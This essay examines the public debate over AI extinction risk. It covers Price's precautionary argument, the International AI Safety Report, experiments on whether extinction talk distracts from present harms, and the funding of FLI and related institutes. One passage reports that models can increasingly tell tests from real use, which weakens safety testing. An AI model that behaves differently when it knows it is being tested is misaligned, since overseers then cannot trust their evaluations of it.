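Huw Price, the philosopher who helped found CSER, thinks scientists can warn of a disaster without being sure it will happen. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was replying to a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

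Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's own engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

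Price also borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's point that the side whose mistake would do more damage has to meet the higher standard of proof. An emergency department examines many people whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because missing one heart attack is much worse than wasting an hour. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that people who dismiss the risk from AI need much stronger evidence than people who ask others to take it seriously.

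The argument is that a loss is worth preventing when its probability multiplied by its size is greater than the cost of preventing it. Suppose the collapse of a dam above a town would do £2 billion of damage. A cautious engineer thinks the chance of a collapse is 1 in 10, and a sceptical one thinks it is 1 in 2,000.

- **A repair costs £500,000.** The expected loss is £200 million by the cautious engineer's estimate and £1 million by the sceptic's. Both are more than the repair costs, so both engineers should support it.
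- **No repair will work, and draining the reservoir costs £100 million.** The cautious engineer should still support this, but the sceptic should not.

The cost divided by the loss gives the probability at which action becomes worthwhile. That probability is 1 in 4,000 for the repair and 1 in 20 for draining the reservoir. The engineers don't need to settle their disagreement before repairing the dam, because they both think the risk is above 1 in 4,000.

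In the same way, people with very different estimates can agree on cheap measures against AI risk, such as research and testing. The estimate matters more for a ban, so Tegmark's comparison with home insurance works less well there. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to be prepared to bomb a data centre, which could start a war. Few people would accept that risk of war to prevent a danger they put at 1 in 1,000, so Yudkowsky and Soares need to be very confident, or at least to persuade others that the risk from AI is very high.

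### Objections to the rule

Critics can object that the rule is useless if people invent the probabilities. Price answers that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that decision makers often have nothing better than experts' rough judgements. People who refuse to act are also making a decision, and they are assuming that the risk is low. This argument is convincing for cheap measures, where a rough probability is enough. It is much less convincing for a ban, because an honest error in the estimate could reverse the decision.

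Philosophers also worry that a tiny chance of a vast loss could justify anything, a problem they call Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill a trillion people. You think he almost certainly can't, but a trillion deaths multiplied by even a tiny chance may still be a large enough expected loss to justify handing over the wallet. Price accepts that this is a real problem for the rule, but he replies that experts, unlike the mugger, have relevant knowledge, and that the probabilities they give for AI are far from tiny.

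That reply depends on the same estimates that, according to the first objection, are invented. If those estimates deserve little trust, so does the claim that the risk is far from tiny. Price can still argue that a critic would need very good reasons to be sure the risk is negligible when so many people who know the field think otherwise. That is a reason to take the warning seriously, but it doesn't support any particular response.

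A fair use of the rule has to count what might be lost by acting, and this is the hardest part to apply. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains why he agreed to advise a new institute that applies mathematics to AI safety. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives on average, because 0.001 times the world's population of about 8.2 billion is 8.2 million. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows whether the institute can lower the risk by that much. Acting can also make things worse. A treaty might give a few governments dangerous power over AI, and if AI is delayed for a long time, people might die whom it could have cured.

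Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a rough standard. By that standard, even a risk as low as that of a large asteroid impact would be about eighty times too high. But airlines repeat the same kind of journey, while humanity would build its first superintelligence only once. The comparison also leaves out what people might gain from superintelligence, so it is more useful as a reminder of how cautious people already are than as a limit for AI.

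### A number, a sentence or a long report

Bengio has spoken to the public by giving his own estimate, signing the CAIS statement, and chairing the *International AI Safety Report*.

A scientist's own estimate of the risk, given as a percentage, is quick to say and easy to remember. It is also clearer than a word like "serious", which one person may take to mean 1 per cent and another 50. But a percentage makes a guess sound precise, and a reporter can pick the scientist whose number makes the best headline. Scientists can also discuss the risk without giving a number. Gowers, for example, writes that he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, and that this is why he wants more people to study the subject.

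A short statement shows that many experts share a worry, but not how strongly each of them holds it or what doubts they have, because a person can only sign it or not. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter that AI company employees signed that July, 1,171 people agreed that there was "a real risk" of AI developing faster than anyone could understand or control. Several gave their reasons in comments, which are more informative than the signatures. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works elsewhere, wanted to establish common knowledge, while the computer scientist Dawn Song pointed to AI agents that can find and exploit flaws in real software.

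The *International AI Safety Report* has enough space to describe the disagreement. A team of writers under Bengio drafts it and has the final say on the text. Outside reviewers from universities, companies and civil society comment on the drafts, as does a panel whose members about thirty governments, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD chose. Governments approve the summaries of the United Nations' climate reports line by line, but they do not approve this report that way. The report describes evidence and does not recommend policies, which helps countries as different as Britain and China to take part.

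The first full edition, published in January 2025, said that experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time could not cause a loss of control. It reported that they disagreed about the next several years. Some considered a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others made Price's argument that even a modest probability deserved attention because the result would be so severe. The report did not average these views or say which group was right.

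The February 2026 edition still said that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, but added that they were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without help. It also warned that testing had become harder because models could more often distinguish tests from real use. Both editions describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may act too late. The editions explain this choice clearly to officials without telling them which risk to prefer.

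The climate reports define their terms, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. The AI report more often refers to what "some experts" believe, which could mean three people or half the field. The surveys could help here if the writers explained the surveys' weaknesses.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition came out about five months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The team has tried to keep up by publishing shorter updates between editions. Political support can change too. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, although most leading AI companies are American.

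The International AI Safety Report is read mainly by officials and their advisers, and each edition came out shortly before an international AI summit, in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Each is more than 200 pages long, so most other people will only learn about it from the news. The report gives no single probability of catastrophe that reporters can put in a headline, which makes it more accurate than a p(doom) estimate but much less likely to spread.

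Experiments by the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, published in 2020, suggest that scientists who admit to being unsure lose less trust than they may fear. People trusted a figure with a numerical range only slightly less than a figure without one. Vague statements that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. The experiments dealt with matters such as unemployment and migration rather than predictions of human extinction. Open disagreement between experts may also reduce trust more than a range does.

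A scientist who shares Hubinger's estimate could still use the best parts of the long report in a short interview. She could say that she puts the risk at about 10 per cent, that many of her colleagues put it far lower, and that they disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. She could add that the tests she is asking for would be worth their cost even if her colleagues were right. This last point is the most persuasive, but only if the tests are cheap enough to make it true.

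## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Many critics of the institutes think that talk of existential risk takes society's attention and money away from harms AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests and stolen artwork. For example, a scientist who spends a five-minute interview on extinction has no time left to discuss these harms. Versions of this distraction argument go back to at least 2016, but it became common in 2023, after the pause letter and the CAIS statement on extinction.

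### The critics' case

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), whose work FLI had cited in the pause letter, were among the first to reply to it. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they supported some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, and that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. In their view, companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media was spreading prejudice and false information, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people.

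They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors, called ignoring such harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

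FLI did raise some of these harms in the letter, asking about propaganda and lost jobs. But it presented them mostly as future problems, while Gebru and her co-authors were writing about people AI was already hurting.

In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk "not constructive", a judgment that *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes and disputes. The editorial argued that stories about all-powerful machines encourage countries to race each other, which helps companies attract investment and resist regulation. It also argued that these stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of what the rules should be.

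In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote that company laboratories publish reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They cited the voluntary promises that AI companies made to President Biden in summer 2023, which they considered toothless and aimed at theoretical dangers. Meanwhile, they said, landlords, courts and hospitals were using AI that discriminates, and employers were using software that cheats workers of their wages.

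Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* offers a reason why people might not worry about both extinction and present harms, which is that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. A danger that could kill everyone is obviously more likely to get that attention than a faulty credit score.

The argument combines the claim that individuals worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction with the claim that governments, funders and newsrooms give those harms less time and money. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, voters might care about biased loan software as much as before, even if their parliament spends its time on superintelligence instead.

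### Three experiments with headlines

BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) puts the claim about individuals as a question: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether people react this way. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total, most of them American, between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

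Three groups each read five headlines with a few lines of text. One group read about existential risk, another about AI's present harms, and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be if they happened. Not every study used all three questions.

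The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The average would rise by 0.25 if one person in four moved up by a point and nobody else changed their answer.

If the distraction argument is right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time. The table compares people who had read about existential risk with those who had read nothing.

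| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
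| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as good evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would pass that threshold by chance even if all 69 were false, so they adjusted the values upwards. After the adjustment, only the first result in the table stays below 0.05. It goes against the distraction argument, because reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing present harms.

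The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 counts somewhat against the claim in the paper's title. It misses the usual threshold for statistical significance by only 0.001, which is no reason to ignore it. The fall was also in the rating of impact, which should drop if talk of human extinction makes bias look trivial. A better reason to doubt the result is that Study 3 asked more people the same question and found a small rise. Chance is therefore the most likely explanation, but a difference between countries is also possible, because half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American.

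Another result, from Study 3, counts more heavily against the claim about individuals. People thought present harms much more likely than existential ones but rated their impact about equally. If misinformation and lost jobs score about as high as a catastrophe for humanity, most readers are not making the comparison that the BMJ article warns about. The similar ratings may partly reflect the scale, which stops at ten and so cannot show that one disaster is a thousand times worse than another.

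The experiments have limits. Participants came from an online panel, read the headlines only once and answered soon afterwards, two years before the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's post. People can also rate two dangers equally high and act on only one. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and asked people to support a petition, but their published test of the distraction argument uses only the three ratings.

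Polls provide some of the missing evidence. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, after three years of prominent warnings about extinction, far more Americans were still concerned about deepfakes than about the end of the human race. The warnings did not leave the public indifferent to present harms.

Fabrizio Gilardi concluded, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that public debate should not be "either-or". His experiments support this for readers, who can worry about a second risk and still worry about the first. But they cannot show that it holds for institutions, which have limited time. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings and spends six on superintelligence, only four remain for everything else.

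### Governments and funders

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the argument about institutions into premises. Risto Uuk works for FLI, which has an obvious interest in the answer. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
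- It helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws for future systems.

For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than talk of existential risk, and it also explains the growing fear. Executives have great influence over policy, but tobacco and energy companies also had it and used it to play risks down.

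On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where talk of extinction did not distract Governor Gavin Newsom from present harms. In 2024 he signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. One of his objections was that it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as dangerous.

Similarly, Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the CAIS statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, had warned that month that putting hypothetical dangers first diverts resources and "legislative attention", but she called the order "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked it in January 2025 for reasons other than concern about extinction.

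Funding for work on present harms also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's group $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave another $1.33 million over three. It gave Gebru's research institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, without giving a deadline.

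These figures rule out a collapse in funding, but the field may still have received less than it would have without the warnings. Suppose foundations gave $10 million a year to work on bias before the warnings about extinction and $15 million afterwards, but would have given $20 million without them. The warnings would then have cost the field $5 million a year even though its income rose by half. Researchers cannot measure such a loss from simple counts, because they would also need to know what would have happened without the warnings.

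Google search data have the same weakness. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after the spring of 2023 than before. But Trippenbach and colleagues found that hardly anyone was searching for "AI extinction", so interest in it could not have displaced much. Data from the autumn of 2026 would be a harder test.

Critics also cite evidence about what governments discuss. For *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms in them into 14 categories, from discrimination to the environmental impact of computing. In their view, the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI concentrated on technical safety and catastrophe, and they call the difference between that focus and the wider range of risks and harms a "visibility gap".

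At the Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned existential risk or related dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The summit had a fixed number of sessions, so time spent on one subject did come at the expense of another. The British organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues add that climate summits also leave air pollution to others. This defence is fair only if somebody else takes up the neglected subject, and Domínguez Hernández and colleagues doubt that anyone is doing so. However, they did not count agenda items or compare years, so they show a mismatch but do not show that talk of extinction caused it.

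If anything has drawn attention from present harms in U.S. federal policy, it may be ordinary computer security rather than talk of extinction. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) covers 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. These documents address the security and robustness of AI systems more often than most social, economic and environmental risks, as the critics would expect, but also more often than most emerging risks.

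*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) describes a related dispute over whether research on the moral status of machines takes resources from research on biased algorithms. The two fields publish at similar rates but differ greatly in funding and influence on policy. The paper adds that this does not prove that one displaces the other, and critics of existential risk should be similarly cautious.

### Newsrooms

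If talk of extinction draws attention from present harms anywhere, it should do so in newspapers, because a front page has only one lead story. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports on a paper by academic ethicists who blame both the people who predict disaster and the journalists who invite those predictions.

Journalists look for catastrophe even when the institutes don't stress it, as coverage of FLI's mild first letter showed. Present harms can also make news, as suicides linked to chatbots did in August 2025. A story about a named person who died and a grieving family is stronger than one about a probability. Wage theft by scheduling software lacks that advantage and might struggle to get coverage even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

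### What makes it a distraction

Whether warnings about extinction take too much attention from present harms depends on how likely extinction is, just as whether a hospital should move two nurses from a busy ward to prepare for an epidemic depends on how likely the epidemic is. People who call talk of extinction a distraction are assuming that the danger is small or imaginary, and Hanna and Bender say so openly. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate could accept that the warnings take some attention from biased software and still think they are worth giving.

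*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) defends the critics' assumption. It argues that sixty years after Good described an intelligence explosion, none of the developments that would have to come first had appeared, whereas lost jobs, bias and concentrated power were plain to see. The point about present harms still holds, but the claim that no such developments had appeared is now harder to defend. Nine months later, Amodei wrote that AI was speeding up progress by helping to build its successors, which is one of the things sceptics said was missing, though it is not yet an intelligence explosion.

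### Attempts at common ground

Some researchers reject the choice between present and future harms because they think present harms can grow into future ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrow the idea of a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with but would not destroy humanity itself. A war between great powers is the usual example. They argue that AI can already act this way by shifting power between states, companies and citizens, and by damaging the information people rely on. If false stories spread by AI kept people from trusting health officials during an engineered pandemic, for instance, a present harm would have made an existential one worse without any superintelligence.

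The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a danger that builds up gradually "accumulative", and contrasts it with a "decisive" one, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine. On this view, people lose power over their own lives both when nobody can appeal against a biased algorithm and when nobody can switch off a machine.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their account as a hypothesis, and its weak point is whether the harm would be permanent. Societies have recovered from censorship, propaganda and extreme inequality, so the hypothesis needs a reason why they could not recover this time. It may also fail to satisfy the critics. A man arrested because of a faulty face match has a complaint whether or not it relates to extinction, and valuing his case as an early warning still puts extinction first.

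People can agree on what to do without settling this question. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, take the danger of extinction seriously and argue that work on AI's current problems could help prevent it. The Noema article calls that danger an illusion but also says that addressing present concerns can counter longer-term existential risks.

Researchers rarely try to address future and present dangers together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers on AI safety, which mainly studies future dangers, and AI ethics, which mainly studies present ones. They used a language model to classify how each paper treats the other field, and checked a sample themselves. About 95 per cent did not engage with the other field in any depth. Only 32 papers attacked it, most of them ethics papers, while 59 tried to connect the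 two. The public quarrel therefore gives a poor picture of the research, in which papers neglect the other field much more often than they attack it.

The existing links between AI safety and AI ethics research depend on few people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 5 per cent of the papers account for more than 85 per cent of the links between the fields.

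Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think testing is the most promising place to start. Ethics researchers checking whether a hiring system is fair and safety researchers checking whether a model deceives people both need tests that measure what they are supposed to measure, and researchers in both fields complain that many tests do not. On other problems, the two fields' goals conflict. For example, methods for stopping a language model from producing abuse can also bias it against minorities.

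Safety researchers and ethics researchers disagree most clearly about whether companies should publish their models for anyone to download. Safety researchers worry that criminals or terrorists will misuse a published model, which companies cannot withdraw once people have downloaded it. Ethics researchers worry that if companies keep their models closed, a few of them will control a technology that everyone else depends on. A government can satisfy both groups by funding better tests, but it has to side with one of them when it decides whether to allow a model's release.

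## Who pays for the warnings, and whose interests do they serve?

Most of the money behind the warnings comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology, some of whom have also invested in AI companies. These companies also issue warnings, and they spend far more on politics than the institutes do. Critics therefore suspect that talk of extinction serves the companies, the donors or the people who issue the warnings.

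### FLI's donors

Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015 and $4 million in 2021, according to VICE World News. The first gift paid for research grants, and FLI awarded $7 million to 37 projects in the opening round. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave far more in 2021. InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks the funding of campaign groups, puts his gift at $665.8 million. Most of it was in Shiba Inu, a joke currency whose creators had sent Buterin a vast quantity unasked, so the figure is the gift's value on paper, not the amount FLI could spend.

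The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has little of that fortune left in its own accounts. It reported $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations in 2022, compared with $9.9 million in 2023. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 list $45.2 million, or 99 per cent of the year's revenue, from the Lightcone Foundation, a related charity whose board includes FLI's executive director. This money most likely came originally from Buterin's gift.

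The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) finances are hard for an outsider to follow. Its *Finances* page reports that it received $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024 and covered the rest of its costs from its endowment. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which summarises the tax filings, lists revenue of $21.3 million for the same year. FLI probably treats transfers from related charities as part of its endowment, while the tax authorities count them as income.

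FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, up from about $17 million in 2024. It gave $26.7 million to other charities and spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, which was 12.5 per cent of the total, or about 30 per cent of what remained after the grants. Media and outreach took 11 per cent of the 2024 budget, roughly $1.9 million, so this spending about tripled in a year. These shares probably understate what FLI spends on influencing public opinion, because it counts salaries separately and some of its grants and awards may also pay for films and videos. The 2026 advertising campaign, at up to $8 million, could cost more than all of FLI's marketing in 2025.

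According to FLI, Buterin's gift was unconditional, and he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. Jaan Tallinn is the one donor who does influence its positions, and he has been on its five-person board since the beginning. FLI refuses money from large technology companies and from any company trying to build AGI, but this rule does not stop its directors from investing in AI companies. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

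### The other institutes

Several of the other institutes have relied on Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

| Organisation | Some of its largest gifts |
|---|---|
| MIRI | $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy (2020); $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and about $4 million from Buterin (2021) |
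| FHI, Oxford | Up to £13.4 million from Open Philanthropy (2018) |
| CFI, Cambridge | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust (2015) |
| CAIS | $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy and $6.5 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX (2022) |
| LawZero, Montreal | About $30 million from private donors, including Tallinn, FLI and Open Philanthropy (2025); CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany (2026) |

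The Leverhulme Trust differs from the other funders because its fortune came from soap. LawZero is a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported a grant to LawZero from two governments, worth almost five times what FLI spent in 2025. Public money on this scale is new in the field. It makes Bengio less dependent on private donors, although he now has to satisfy two governments.

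### The Nya Dagbladet grant

In August 2022 Max Tegmark wrote a letter confirming a $100,000 grant to a foundation that the Swedish online newspaper Nya Dagbladet was setting up. Expo (2023), a Swedish magazine that investigates the far right, found the letter through a public records request and published the story the following January. Nya Dagbladet had printed antisemitic articles, and one of its editors had urged readers to support a violent neo-Nazi group.

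FLI never paid the money. Tegmark told VICE World News that FLI was "simply not aware of the extreme nature" of Nya Dagbladet when it first considered the proposal. In its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023), FLI said it had taken Nya Dagbladet for a right-of-centre newspaper critical of the establishment, and one of the few in Sweden to oppose stationing nuclear weapons there. FLI said later checks showed how extreme it was, and that it rejected the proposal in November, weeks before Expo first asked about it on 15 December.

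Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for the paper, which raised the question of nepotism. Tegmark replied that his brother had worked without pay and would have received nothing from the grant.

If FLI's dates are right, it turned the paper down without pressure from the press, and there is no sign that it shared the paper's views. Other parts of its reply are less convincing. FLI called the letter a non-binding statement of intent, with more checks to follow, but Tegmark had written that FLI had approved the grant and would transfer the money promptly once the foundation was registered. Expo also reported that he at first denied offering funds. FLI uses the word "offer" only for sending a contract, which may explain the denial, but most people would call a letter promising $100,000 an offer.

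FLI had promised a newspaper a grant for a media project about the risks FLI works on, but had barely examined the newspaper's politics. It has since said it would look into the staff and history of little-known applicants before going further.

### What the industry spends

AI companies and their investors put much more money into politics than the institutes put into communication.

| Who | Purpose | Amount |
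|---|---|---|
| FLI | Marketing and communications, 2025 | $5.8 million |
| FLI | "Protect What's Human" campaign, 2026 | Up to $8 million |
| Build American AI | Advertising for a single national AI law, announced November 2025 | $10 million |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Lobbying in Washington, 2025 | About $3 million each |
| Meta | Lobbying in Washington, 2025 | About $26 million |
| Meta | State election groups, planned for 2026 | $65 million |
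| Leading the Future | Raised for elections, 2025 | About $125 million |
| Anthropic | Gift to Public First Action, February 2026 | $20 million |

Leading the Future supports candidates who want light regulation of AI, and Build American AI is its advertising arm. Most of Leading the Future's money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife. Public First Action, run by two former members of Congress, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

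The figures are not strictly comparable, because some are money raised and others money spent, and Meta lobbies on many issues besides AI. American law also forbids charities such as FLI from supporting candidates. Still, Leading the Future alone raised more than twenty times what FLI spent on communications in the same year. The figures also exclude ordinary advertising that promotes chatbots as useful.

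### Do the warnings sell AI?

A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors. In an article summarised by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review described Anthropic's public messaging as a master class in "narrative capture". In October 2026, the month Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing, its co-founder Jack Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok that the singularity, the point at which technology outstrips the abilities of its makers, had already begun. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when the British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence that September, he said some people feared the end of humanity and others saw "marketing hype" before AI companies sold their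 shares.

Roughly 100 of the prospectus's 335 pages deal with risks. This is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, since American companies have to disclose risks to investors, who can sue if they don't. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic told investors its position on safety could bring political backlash or "disproportionate regulatory action". This is relevant to the charge of hype, because a company that thought of its warnings purely as advertising would have little reason to list them as a danger to the business. The warnings may well be both, as a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff while annoying a government.

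The charge that these warnings are marketing doesn't fit the institutes well. FLI has no AI to sell, and it wants to ban the product that AI companies are promising their investors. Its warnings could still make the technology sound more impressive than it is, whatever FLI intends. A reader who concludes that a company's AI might take over the world may also conclude that it can probably do ordinary business tasks such as accounting.

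Critics also say that alarm leads to rules that favour large companies. Suppose a licence to develop AI costs $5 million a year in tests and paperwork. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. The start-up might sell itself to the larger company instead of paying. When an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage in this way, economists call it regulatory capture.

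Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI and Meta opposed it anyway, which suggests they didn't see safety rules as a way to crush small competitors. Leading the Future's budget is further evidence that much of the industry wants fewer rules and funds politicians who agree.

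Anthropic's own lobbying is harder to judge. In October 2026 somebody leaked a federal bill that the company had drafted and privately given to members of Congress. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He was unsure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's published proposals written as a bill, and that the draft left out some laws the company would like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it will settle for.

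Weak national rules would help small AI companies too, so this differs from the usual case of regulatory capture. The worry is that Anthropic's reputation for safety could persuade lawmakers that they don't need rules stricter than its draft.

### A few donors and one movement

Many of the donors belong to the effective altruism movement or are close to it. Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and arithmetic, how to do the most good with their money or careers. Some prioritize existential risk because so many future lives could depend on it. Open Philanthropy and FTX's charitable giving both grew out of the movement. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud. The movement also has close ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

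Critics have a good case that these donors influence which dangers the public hears about. FLI spends as much in about eleven days as the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's group in a three-year grant in 2023. Her group has other donors, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Still, a group with FLI's income can buy advertisements in five states, which most groups working on present harms cannot do.

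Turing and Wiener expressed the worry about AI before any of the institutes existed, and Hinton and Bengio reached it after long careers in universities and companies, so donors did not invent it. Rich donors can give an idea a larger audience without making it true or false, as they did for both the movement against slavery and much quack medicine. Their wealth is a reason to look for independent evidence and to be careful when many organisations appear to agree. FLI, for example, is a large donor, so some of the groups that share its views may also be funded by it.

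If an institute depends on its donors, that should be visible when a donor's interests conflict with the institute's message. The institutes faced such a conflict in November 2026.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They say it uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". The accompanying text says that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

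CAIS gave three grounds for criticising Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*. It said that Anthropic describes self-improving AI as a danger to the public and as an advantage to investors, that in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and that it has lobbied to weaken safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories to the statement by 24 November.

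The leaders of FLI, MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI all signed just as Anthropic's wealth was about to become available to charities. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. That would fund FLI for more than 2,400 years at its 2025 rate of spending. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into a public benefit fund. The money may go to anything from global health to animal welfare, but an institute that works on AI safety had obvious reasons to stay on good terms with the donors. Tegmark and Aguirre signed even though Tallinn, their fellow board member, had been one of Anthropic's first large investors.

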